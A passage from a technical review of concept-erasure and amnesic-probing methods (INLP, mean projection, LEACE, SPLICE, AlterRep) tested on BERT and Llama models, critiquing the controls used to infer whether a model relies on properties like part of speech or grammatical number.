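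They found signs of such duplication in BERT. They estimated how much information each half of the fourth-layer vector holds about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half held 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half held 2.6, but the whole vector held only 2.7. Most of the information in one half was therefore also in the other.

They hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to use every copy. They then used the probe to change the sentence structure that the vector represents, instead of erasing it. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, edits made with ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, but edits made with the new probes showed that the model did use syntax. In two models trained on entailment, even the new probes never shifted the probabilities by more than 1%. Those models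 answered "entailment" to every test question about sentence structure, with or without the edits, so they probably did not use syntax to answer them.

INLP deals with simple duplication by training a new probe after each deletion. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is necessary. In one of its tasks, small networks read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Researchers often test such a network by deleting only the direction that a probe finds. But when Jiang trained a new probe after this deletion, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs across three tasks.

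On the odd–even task and another that tracks a sequence of permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction. Jiang then kept deleting directions until the probes failed or 100 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks then lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. They lost at most 3.9% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions instead. The networks therefore depended heavily on the information, and the first deletion had a small effect because of the method.

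In one run, after Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new linear probe for odd or even scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. The erased property was the answer to the task, and Jiang had edited the vector after the network's last main layer, so the vector must still have contained the answer in a form that the probe missed.

### Leaks through a choice among many words

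A linear head can reveal a property that a linear probe misses, as in the earlier example with four words. Ravfogel and colleagues give a simpler case in their work on log-linear guardedness. Four equal clusters of points lie in a plane, one in each quadrant. The points in the upper right and lower left have singular subjects, and the rest have plural ones. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so the data already meet the condition for linear guardedness and a linear eraser has nothing to remove.

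A head that chooses among four words can still reveal the subject's number. If its stored vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each quadrant has a different highest-scoring word, so the chosen word identifies the quadrant and therefore whether the subject is singular. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any arrangement in which straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the property.

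To test whether real vectors allow such leaks, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They then trained a classifier to sort the erased vectors into a fixed number of groups so that a second classifier could predict gender from the groups as well as possible. Four to eight groups were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

The classifier in this experiment was trained to form groups that reveal gender. BERT's head was trained to predict words, so it may pick up much less of the erased information. But linear guardedness does not prevent the head's predictions from depending on the property, so the head may still use the property after the erasure even if performance does not fall.

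### Later layers can rebuild the property

If the experimenter erases a property before the last layer, the rest of the network may reconstruct it. BERT largely reconstructed coarse part of speech when Elazar and colleagues erased it from one of the first seven layers in the unmasked setting. When they erased it in the later part of the network, new probes scored 16.57 to 46.39 points below their usual accuracy.

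In the masked setting, early erasures did more lasting damage. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at the second layer, probes at later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, whereas always guessing the most common tag would score 31.76%. They leave the reason for this difference open. Later layers may recover some of the erased information from the special markers that BERT adds to its input, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence. The researchers did not edit the vectors for these markers, so later layers could still use any information they contained.

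Erasing any of the four properties tested in this way improved word prediction at some layers in the unmasked setting. A model that uses part of speech at its last layer might therefore show no drop after an early erasure, because the layers in between have restored the information.

Other researchers have found similar repairs when they disable parts of a network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by checking which parts become more important once the main ones are disabled, and recovers the known backups in a small language model this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensating connections already exist in the undamaged model.

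### What a missing drop can support

Elazar and colleagues expected better erasers to replace INLP once nonlinear methods became available. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method that comes close to completely removing gender from the same kind of biographies. After erasure, three types of nonlinear classifier predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on professions stayed above 73%. On another dataset, the best classifier still beat the guessing baseline by about 7 points.

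A linear eraser supports only a narrower conclusion. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describes the result of linear erasure as reduced linear accessibility, which does not mean that the information is absent. This limit applies to Elazar and colleagues' finding on phrase boundaries, the direct target of Rozanova and colleagues' criticism. Phrase start and phrase end each have only two values, and INLP deleted just 36 and 22 directions for them in the unmasked setting. BERT's accuracy and probabilities hardly changed, so its head barely responds to those directions, but it might still respond to phrase boundaries through other information in the vector.

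Erasing the answer itself, as Rozanova and colleagues did, is a good way to test how much we can conclude when performance does not fall. If a model stays accurate even after the experimenter has supposedly removed the answer, the same procedure could also miss any other property that the model uses.

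## Do more precise removal methods make the control more convincing?

INLP can delete hundreds of directions to remove one property, and the damage makes both the amnesic drop and the recovery hard to interpret. An eraser that deletes only a few directions should preserve more unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested this by repeating the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection (MP) and LEACE. They expected MP and LEACE to reduce performance more than random deletion, and gold labels to restore it to near its original level.

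They covered dependency labels, fine part of speech and coarse part of speech. Elazar and colleagues had tested three other properties but could not share the data for them. Each gold-label run took 8 to 12 hours on a laptop. The published figures come from single runs, although the researchers say the repeat runs they did gave similar results.

### Fewer directions, smaller changes

The table shows their results for the unmasked setting, where intact BERT predicts 94.12% of the words correctly. Similarity is the average cosine between a vector before and after the edit. A cosine of 1 means the vector's direction is unchanged, and 0 means the two vectors are perpendicular.

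| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Similarity | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 0.31 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| | MP | 41 | 0.83 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 0.92 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 0.37 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| | MP | 45 | 0.80 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 0.95 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
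| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 0.80 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| | MP | 12 | 0.91 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 0.89 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

MP and LEACE change the vectors much less than INLP does for the two properties with many labels, and they harm BERT's predictions far less for all three properties. They also hide the property from linear probes about as well as INLP does. For dependency labels, the probe's accuracy fell from 76.77% to 9.73% after INLP and to 14.33% after MP or LEACE, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the most common label.

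MP and LEACE also do more concentrated damage than INLP. After either method removed coarse part of speech, accuracy fell by 67.65 points on determiners and did not change on verbs. INLP lowered accuracy by 79.41 points on determiners and 9.62 points on verbs. But these figures probably come from very few words. All the percentages for determiners are multiples of 1/34 and all those for nouns are multiples of 1/117, which would fit a sample of 34 determiners and 117 nouns. The intact accuracies in this breakdown, such as 42.31% for verbs, look like results from the masked setting.

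The researchers calculated the rank of the test vectors, meaning the number of independent dimensions they occupy. It was 739 before any erasure and, unexpectedly, rose by 17 after MP removed coarse part of speech. They suggest that the projection may have removed some noise, but a projection can't create new dimensions. The rise more likely comes from how NumPy, the library they used, calculates rank. NumPy ignores any component of the data below a threshold proportional to the largest component, so if MP shrinks the largest component, the threshold falls and more small components count. After the three MP erasures, the ranks were 727, 723 and 756, which are exactly 768 minus 41, 45 and 12.

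An eraser that disturbs little else can also leave much of the property encoded nonlinearly. Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the representations of 13 language models, which gave 39 combinations of model and property. In 38 of them, LEACE lowered a probe's accuracy on a related property, such as profession, by at most one point. But a small neural network could still predict the erased property from those vectors with an accuracy that averaged 19.1 points above the majority guess. When they applied their own nonlinear eraser after LEACE, this margin fell to 1.5 points. LEACE is therefore precise in that it disturbs little else, but its small amnesic drop may partly reflect information about the property that it never removed.

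### An uneven comparison with random deletion

INLP fails the information control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because random deletion does more harm than INLP does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link for these two properties. MP and LEACE pass the control for all three properties in both settings.

But the comparison is unfair to INLP because random deletion removes more dimensions. Deleting 779 random directions almost certainly leaves nothing of a 768-dimensional vector, and accuracy falls to 4.67%, as it did in the original experiments with 820. INLP's 779 directions overlap much more, so they lowered the rank by only 629 and left about 110 dimensions. For fine part of speech, random deletion left 3 dimensions and INLP left about 122. INLP's failure therefore shows that deleting nearly all dimensions hurts accuracy more than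 deleting most of them, and it is little evidence of whether BERT uses the property.

For MP and LEACE, the comparison is skewed in the opposite direction. Deleting 12 random directions removes only about 12/768, or 1.6%, of a vector's squared length on average. MP is a perpendicular projection, so the squared cosine similarity gives an estimate of the share of squared length that remains. A similarity of 0.91 means that MP removed about 17%. It removed about 31% for dependency labels and 36% for fine-grained part of speech, compared with 5% to 6% for random deletion.

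MP thus removes six to eleven times as much of the vector as its random counterpart. The directions that separate word classes are among those along which BERT's vectors vary most, and deleting any directions with as much variance might harm the model considerably. Passing this control shows that the chosen directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that they matter because they encode part of speech.

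### A 97-point gain after a 7-point drop

The gold-label results look even better for MP and LEACE. The next table shows them beside the original drop, again for the unmasked setting. The gain in the last column is the restored score minus the score of the same kind of head before retraining.

| Property | Eraser | Drop with BERT's full head | Simplified head before retraining | With gold labels | Gain |
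|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 85.38 | 5.92 | 87.06 | 81.14 |
| | MP | 14.63 | 0.24 | 96.75 | 96.51 |
| | LEACE | 7.30 | 0.11 | 96.58 | 96.47 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 79.52 | 4.95 | 92.23 | 87.28 |
| | MP | 28.73 | 1.22 | 96.81 | 95.59 |
| | LEACE | 23.16 | 0.55 | 96.83 | 96.28 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 21.17 | 0.49 | 96.56 | 96.07 |
| | MP | 7.25 | 0.19 | 96.80 | 96.61 |
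| | LEACE | 3.94 | 1.17 | 96.79 | 95.62 |

The paper lists the MP gain for dependency labels as 95.51, but the gain computed from its own scores is 96.51. The misprint makes LEACE appear to gain more than MP for this property, when MP is actually ahead by 0.04 points, a difference far too small to matter in a single run.

The size of the gains is a bigger problem. BERT lost 7.25 points after MP removed coarse part of speech, yet the paper attributes a gain of 96.61 points to the gold labels, about thirteen times the loss. For LEACE, the gain is 24 times the loss. A footnote attributes the low starting scores to the simplified head. This head probably lacks the small layer that BERT applies to a vector before comparing it with the stored word vectors. Without that layer, the stored vectors are compared with vectors in a form they were never trained on.

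The scores before retraining support this. For dependency labels and fine part of speech, the simplified head does best after INLP, the eraser that destroys the most. After MP and LEACE, it gets at most 1.22% of the words right, less than the 4.67% that BERT's full head gets with no information. These low scores mostly reflect the mismatch between the vectors and the simplified head rather than the effect of erasing a property.

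The paper doesn't report two results that would have separated the causes. The simplified head's accuracy on intact vectors would show how much of the damage comes from removing the component. Its accuracy after retraining on erased vectors without labels would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

BERT's full head is a fairer starting point, although the two heads still differ. Accuracy rises from 86.87% to 96.80% after MP, a gain of 9.93 points, and from 90.18% to 96.79% after LEACE, a gain of 6.61. Both final scores are about 2.7 points higher than the intact model's, so part of even these gains comes from something other than repair.

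More precise erasers make the control less convincing. Retraining and extra information can raise accuracy by a few points even when a model has lost nothing. A gain of that size mattered little in the original experiments, where removing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points. LEACE lowers it by only 3.94 points, so the gain is nearly as large as the drop that the labels are supposed to explain.

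### When the controls disagree

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, INLP fails the information control but does quite well with gold labels. In the unmasked setting, the labels bring accuracy to 87.06% and 92.23%. The masked setting gives a sharper contradiction:

| Property | Intact | After random removal | After INLP | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 56.98 | 9.24 | 16.96 | 61.95 |
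| Fine part of speech | 56.98 | 4.67 | 13.94 | 63.97 |

Random removal again hurts performance more than INLP does, so the first control gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. But restoring the gold labels raises the scores above their intact level, so by the second control the missing labels are enough to explain the whole drop.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues seem to accept both verdicts. They say the information control rules out a causal conclusion for INLP on these properties, but they later take the gains with gold labels, including INLP's, to show that the missing property was at least partly responsible for the drop. A reader who follows their four steps in order would stop at the failed control, before reaching the recovery.

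The two results are compatible, because BERT's frozen head predicts words poorly from vectors that have lost hundreds of dimensions, while a new head can learn to use the dimensions that remain. For dependency labels in the masked setting, INLP left about 335 dimensions, which were enough, together with the labels, to predict words well.

The restored score is also unstable under INLP, so the same property can fail the selectivity control badly in one study and pass it easily in another. For masked dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues had obtained 20.46%, and the repetition gave 61.95% with the same model, property and eraser. The researchers attribute the differences between the two studies largely to random factors in INLP, which affect how many rounds it needs, but the number of rounds can't explain this gap. The original run used two more rounds of 41 directions each, which could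 have deleted at most 82 of the 335 remaining dimensions, yet it seems to have left nothing.

### Why MP and LEACE restore the same accuracy

MP and LEACE give almost identical restored scores, differing by at most 0.17 points in the unmasked setting and 0.31 in the masked setting. This similarity is expected from the mathematics, so it is not evidence that the two methods confirm each other.

Suppose a property has *n* classes. Class *i* makes up a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the words and has mean vector *μ*<sub>i</sub>, and *μ* is the mean of all words. For each class, MP deletes the direction from the mean of all other words to the mean of that class. The overall mean is a weighted average of these two, so the direction is

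*μ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub> = (*μ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*)/(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

LEACE deletes the directions in which the representation covaries with the labels. The proof in *LEACE* that equal class means imply zero covariance also gives these directions. The covariance of the representation with the label for class *i* is

*p*<sub>i</sub>(*μ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*)

Both expressions are multiples of *μ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*, so the two erasers delete the same subspace. This subspace has at most *n* − 1 dimensions, because the differences *μ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ* add up to zero when weighted by class size.

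MP and LEACE therefore have the same kernel, so a retrained linear head can do equally well after either one. Small differences in its performance can come from training, rounding or incomplete convergence. Because the shared kernel makes similar results expected, they are not independent evidence that either method removed the right information.

The frozen head does respond to the difference between MP and LEACE. BERT loses 14.63 points when MP erases dependency labels but only 7.30 when LEACE does, and for coarse part of speech the losses are 7.25 and 3.94. The apparent importance of a property can thus double depending on the choice of range. LEACE stays closer to the original vectors, partly because it preserves their overall mean, whereas a plain projection such as MP can shift every vector in the same direction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying MP first because it is faster,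 and adding LEACE if the controls give reason for doubt. But the gold-label control can't reveal a problem with the range, so anyone who cares about the size of the drop should run both.

Larger models show the same sensitivity. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE or SAL to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The form of SAL they used is a perpendicular projection that deletes the same kind of subspace as MP. They measured the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model, so lower is better.

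| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

A predictor based only on token frequencies needs 2.90 bits for the LLaMA text and 2.66 for the Pythia text. After SAL, all three models do worse than that. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the causal effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. Their argument assumes that the eraser with the smaller effect gives the more accurate estimate, which is plausible if SAL's extra harm comes from damaging other features. But LEACE could still cause some of the same damage, and it also leaves Pythia 12B worse than the frequency baseline.

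The choice of eraser can even change where in the model a property seems to matter. The same paper repeated amnesic probing at each layer of BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP reduced the representation's rank by 360 and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE reduced the rank by 17, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### SPLICE: keeping the task while deleting the property

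LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the vectors, but even that can remove most of what a task needs. Holstege and colleagues showed this with a BERT model they had trained to recognise biographies of professors. They selected biographies so that being male and being a professor went together 90% of the time, then erased gender from the vectors. The squared size of the covariance between the vectors and the professor label fell to 7% of its original value after LEACE and to 0.1% after SAL.

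Their own eraser, SPLICE (Simultaneous Projection for Linear Concept Removal and Covariance Preservation), keeps this covariance exactly. Let *x* be the representation, *z* the property and *y* the task label. SPLICE looks for a matrix *P* that meets two constraints:

*P* Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0 and *P* Cov(*x*, *y*) = Cov(*x*, *y*)

The kernel constraint, which LEACE also satisfies, makes the property linearly unpredictable. The range constraint keeps the directions that covary with the task unchanged. Of the matrices that meet both constraints, SPLICE uses the one that moves the vectors least. It therefore has the same kernel as LEACE, but its range is chosen to preserve information about the task.

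Holstege and colleagues included SPLICE in their experiment on gender stereotypes in frozen Llama models. They gave the models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that", using 320 professions with stereotype and factual scores from earlier research. SPLICE erased the stereotype score from the models' representations while preserving their covariance with the factual score. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 would mean the odds did not change.

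| Model | Score | Intact | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers nearly eliminate the response to stereotypes and slightly reverse it. SPLICE keeps far more of the response to factual gender, which is a clear improvement for someone who wants a less biased model.

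SPLICE is harder to trust as a test of what the original model used. It preserves a covariance by strengthening whatever signal about the task is left, so the edited vector can contain a stronger cue than the original did. Both Llama 2 models responded more strongly to factual gender after SPLICE than before any edit. When Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor rose from 15.71 to 78.17. Similarly, when they erased smiling from photographs of faces and preserved its covariance with wearing glasses, SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

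Our earlier example with two nouns shows how this could mislead an experimenter. The representation is (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the grammatical number of the subject and *b* is that of the nearest noun. The two agree in 95% of sentences. We erase *b* and tell SPLICE that the task label is *a*.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Share of sentences | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 47.5% | (0.1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
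| Singular | Plural | 2.5% | (1.9, 0) | (10, 9) |
| Plural | Singular | 2.5% | (−1.9, 0) | (−10, −9) |
| Plural | Plural | 47.5% | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.53, −0.47) |

Now take a head that relies only on the nearest noun, choosing "locks" whenever the second coordinate is positive. It starts with 95% accuracy. After LEACE, its input is always zero and its accuracy falls to 50%, which correctly shows that it used *b*. After SPLICE, the sign of the second coordinate matches the subject in every sentence, so the head's accuracy rises to 100%. An experimenter would see no drop and wrongly conclude that the head did not need the property.

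In the same example, SPLICE has to amplify the remaining signal more as the property and the task become more correlated. It divides what remains after erasure by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is their correlation, which multiplies the signal by about 5 when *ρ* is 0.9 and by about 50 when it is 0.99. If *a* and *b* always agree, the directions to delete and to preserve are the same, and no matrix can do both. Holstege and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, once the data are rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the subspaces for the property and the task share no direction.

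That assumption would fail in the experiments that started this debate. BERT's task is to predict words, so *y* would be the word and *z* its part of speech. If every word had only one part of speech, the mean vector for verbs would be a weighted average of the means for "locks", "opens" and all the other verbs. SPLICE would then have to delete the differences between the part-of-speech means while preserving the differences between the word means that produce them. The problem remains even though many words can take more than one tag, because the means of about 30,000 vocabulary entries probably span all 768 dimensions, and the only matrix that preserves every dimension is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

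A researcher could give SPLICE a narrower task, as Holstege and colleagues did with factual gender, but would then have to decide in advance which information counts as the task. SPLICE can still have difficulty with a narrower task. In another test, the models had to work out which of 40 professions a pronoun referred to. SPLICE beat the other erasers in two of three Llama models when applied to the last layer, but Llama 2 7B became less accurate as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to more layers. They suspect that preserving the covariance with 40 professions at once contributed to the drop, and say they have no theory of when preserving covariance should help.

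## Which further tests would show that the original model used the property?

The main problem with the gold-label control is that a new head produces the restored score, and more precise erasers do not change that. A few extra runs would show how much of that score is due to the labels. But to find out what BERT's own head uses, an experimenter has to leave that head in place and find cases where rival explanations predict different answers.

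### Gold labels against shuffled labels

The published control compares a frozen head without labels to a retrained head with them, so it changes two things. A fairer comparison would retrain the head in each of four runs and change only its input, pairing an intact or erased representation with gold or shuffled labels.

The experimenter shuffles the labels randomly among the words in both the training and test data, so "locks" might be labeled "determiner". Each label stays as common as before, and the head keeps the same number of weights. But the labels now carry no information, so the head performs best when its predictions don't depend on them.

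If *A* is the accuracy of the retrained head, we can define two gains:

*L* = *A*(erased, gold) − *A*(erased, shuffled)

*B* = *A*(intact, gold) − *A*(intact, shuffled)

*L* is what correct labels add after the erasure, and *B* is what they add when nothing is missing. The difference *L* − *B*, which we can call label-specific recovery, is the part of the gain that depends on the erasure. The same four scores can be grouped another way:

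*L* − *B* = [*A*(intact, shuffled) − *A*(erased, shuffled)] − [*A*(intact, gold) − *A*(erased, gold)]

The first bracket is the accuracy a retrained head loses because of the erasure. The second is the accuracy still lost when the gold labels are restored, so it estimates how much other useful information the eraser destroyed.

This scheme is a proposal based on the problems described so far, not an established procedure. Elazar and colleagues measured two of the four scores, one for erased vectors with gold labels in their control and one for intact vectors with gold labels, for which a footnote reports a gain. Results from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues show why the missing scores matter. After LEACE erased fine part of speech in the masked setting, BERT's own head got 37.60% of the words right. With gold labels and a retrained head, accuracy reached 66.80%, which is 9.82 points above intact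 BERT. Repairing the damage from erasure cannot account for those 9.82 points, and without the other runs we can't tell how much of the remaining gain it accounts for.

The next table applies the scheme to the earlier invented examples, in which a head chooses a verb. In the first two rows, the experimenter tests for the number of the nearest noun, which the head ignores. In the last two, they test for the subject's number, which the head uses.

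| What the eraser does | Intact, shuffled | Intact, gold | Erased, shuffled | Erased, gold | *L* − *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the subject's number to where the frozen head can't read it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Deletes the subject's number, which correlates with the nearest noun's | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| Deletes only the subject's number | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
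| Deletes the subject's number and the action | 100% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 25 |

The scheme corrects the mistake in the first row. The published control would have shown a full recovery there, but the labels add nothing, so *L* is 0. The scheme also gives the right result in the last row, where a loss of 50 points remains with gold labels, which shows that the eraser removed something besides number.

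The second row is still misleading, because label-specific recovery is 45 points for a property that the head ignores and 50 points for one that it relies on completely. Even the most careful retraining won't distinguish these cases, because the labels for the nearest noun replace the information that the eraser destroyed.

### Sentences in which the nouns disagree

The two cases are easy to separate using sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. In the correlated example, these make up 5% of sentences, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The original head gets all of them right because it follows the subject, while the restored head gets all of them wrong because it copies the label of the nearest noun. The restored head still has an overall accuracy of 95%, so an experimenter should report accuracy on these sentences separately.

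In the test set that Canby and colleagues drew from Wikipedia, about 50,000 sentences have a noun other than the subject just before the verb. In about 15,000 of these, that noun differs from the subject in grammatical number. Their rounded counts give a correlation of only about 0.17 between the two nouns' grammatical number, compared with 0.9 in the invented example. Erasing the nearest noun's number would therefore damage information about the subject's number much less than in the example, though other pairs of properties may correlate more strongly.

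Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested BERT on similar disagreements, such as "The skater that the officers love is/are happy", where "officers" is closer to the verb but "skater" is its subject. Before any edit, the smaller standard BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 95% of such sentences. That result alone is good evidence that BERT mostly follows the subject here, and obtaining it requires no probe or eraser.

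The test can only rule out a rival property that someone has thought of. If the two properties always coincide, or if removing either one changes the model's behaviour equally, the experiment can't show which one the model used. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this the Rashomon effect and regard it as a general limit on causal probing.

A model that seems to use an abstract property may instead use several more specific ones. BERT, for example, might have separate features for "and", "or" and "but" rather than one shared feature for coordinating conjunctions. To test this, an experimenter could fit the eraser on contexts for "and" and "but", then apply it to contexts for "or". If accuracy falls more on "or" than on words outside the class, a shared feature becomes more likely.

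### Putting the class average back

A frozen head has no place for an extra label, but an experimenter can write the label into the representation instead. For each value *z* of the property, we average whatever the eraser removed from the examples with that value:

*m*(*z*) = average of *h* − *r*(*h*) over examples labelled *z*

We then give the frozen head the vector *r*(*h*) + *m*(*z*). This vector has the usual 768 numbers, and each class has the same mean as before the erasure. Because nothing is retrained, any recovery comes from the original head's response to the difference between the class means. For the matching shuffled comparison, we add the mean for a randomly chosen class instead.

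This solves the retraining problem but not the correlation problem. In the example with 768 coordinates, the eraser for the nearest noun deletes the first coordinate, which holds the subject's number. The average of that coordinate is 0.9 when the nearest noun is singular and −0.9 when it is plural, because the nouns usually agree. When we add the average back, the frozen head chooses the verb that matches the nearest noun, and accuracy returns to 95%.

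The disagreeing sentences again show the error, since the original model follows the subject in all of them and the restored model follows the nearest noun. A more thorough solution is to fit both the eraser and the averages on a balanced sample, in which the nouns disagree as often as they agree. The first coordinate then has the same average for both values of the nearest noun, so the eraser has nothing to delete and accuracy doesn't fall. This is why Kumar and colleagues' models for real text kept their accuracy after INLP on uncorrelated data. But the experimenter must know the rival property and have enough disagreeing examples.

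*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a nonlinear relative of this restoration. An encoder *e* turns the representation into a version that should be independent of the property, and a decoder *d* learns to rebuild the original from that version and the label. Given a different label, the decoder estimates what the vector would have been with the other value. In one experiment, the researchers edited the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, and passed them to its frozen head:

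*h*′ = *h* + *β*[*d*(*e*(*h*), non-toxic) − *d*(*e*(*h*), toxic)]

With *β* = 1, the nonlinear edit lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074. Mean matching, a simpler edit based on class averages, lowered it to 0.095, with about the same similarity to the prompt as the nonlinear edit. Both edits clearly affect the frozen head's output, but they may have changed more than toxicity. After the nonlinear edit, similarity to the prompt fell from 0.387 to 0.352, and the unedited model assigned the text a slightly lower probability.

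The method's guarantees also assume that the property is independent of everything else in the representation, which is false in the correlated example. There, the subject's number predicts the nearest noun's number, so the encoder would have to discard the subject's number. The decoder would then estimate the subject's number from the label, just as the class average does.

### Writing in the opposite value

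Changing the property to another value is a more specific test than deleting it, because we can predict which answer the model should give instead. After deletion, we can predict only that the model will do worse, and many kinds of damage have that effect.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues built such an edit, AlterRep, from INLP. For a property with two values, INLP finds a set of perpendicular directions *w*, each of which helps to separate the values. Let *h*<sub>N</sub> be the part of the representation that remains after INLP deletes those directions. If each *w* has length 1, AlterRep produces two vectors:

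*h*<sup>+</sup> = *h*<sub>N</sub> + *α* Σ |*w* · *h*| *w*

*h*<sup>−</sup> = *h*<sub>N</sub> − *α* Σ |*w* · *h*| *w*

The sum runs over all the directions. The absolute values put *h*<sup>+</sup> on the positive side of every INLP classifier and *h*<sup>−</sup> on the negative side, whichever side *h* was on. The number *α* sets the strength of the edit.

They used it to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the officers love" in the sentence about the skater. A reader who wrongly places the missing verb inside this clause will make it agree with "officers". So if BERT relies on clause boundaries, editing the representation of the blank to encode that it is inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and editing it to encode that it is outside should cause fewer. Neither edit should affect agreement when both nouns have the same number, or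 when the sentence has no relative clause.

The researchers designed the training sentences to keep other information out of the edit. The sentences used only past-tense verbs, so that the directions would not encode a verb's number. The same words appeared inside and outside relative clauses, as "book" does in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The researchers edited one layer at a time, using eight directions and *α* = 4, and left the rest of BERT unchanged.

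The results partly matched the predictions. Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average of 8% of the probability it split between "is" and "are". Writing "inside the clause" in the middle layers raised this share by up to 14 points. Writing "outside the clause" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the edit lowered the share by up to 16 points. It did not change significantly in the sentences where the researchers expected no change, and edits along ten sets of random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

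General damage is a poor explanation when pushing a representation one way makes errors more common and pushing it the opposite way makes them rarer. The effect also appeared, though more weakly, when the researchers found the directions using one type of relative clause and tested them on another, which suggests that BERT's representation of relative clauses is partly shared across types. Probes could detect clause boundaries at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the expected effect.

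AlterRep can still mislead if its probes rely on a correlated feature. In the example with 768 coordinates, a probe for the nearest noun's number uses the coordinate for the subject's number. AlterRep would flip that coordinate, and the verb would change every time, although the head ignores the nearest noun. Sentences in which the two nouns differ in number can again reveal the problem. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the nearest noun is already plural, so setting its number to plural should change nothing. If the verb switches from "locks" to "lock", the edit has altered something else.

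### Testing the edits themselves

Canby and colleagues measured how well several edits do what researchers intend. They tested the edits on subject–verb agreement in BERT, using more than a million Wikipedia sentences. They used 40% of the data to build the edits, 40% to train separate validation probes and 20% for testing. One validation probe predicts the grammatical number of the subject, which the edits are meant to change, and another predicts the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank, which the edits should leave unchanged.

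The two numbers were independent in the data used to train the validation probes. The researchers deliberately left them correlated in the data used to build the edits, because such correlations are often impossible to remove in practice.

Their scores compare probabilities using the total variation distance *δ*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. **Completeness** measures whether the edit changed its target. For an edit that writes in a new value, it is

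*C* = 1 − *δ*(probe's output after the edit, certainty in the new value)

For an edit that removes a property with *k* values, it is

*C* = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × *δ*(probe's output after the edit, equal probabilities)

Suppose the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after an attempt to remove grammatical number. This is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

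**Selectivity** measures whether the other property stayed the same:

*S* = 1 − *δ*(output after the edit, output before it)/*m*

Here *m* is the largest possible change from the original output, so *S* lies between 0 and 1. **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). It is low if either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has poor reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

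The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Edit | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
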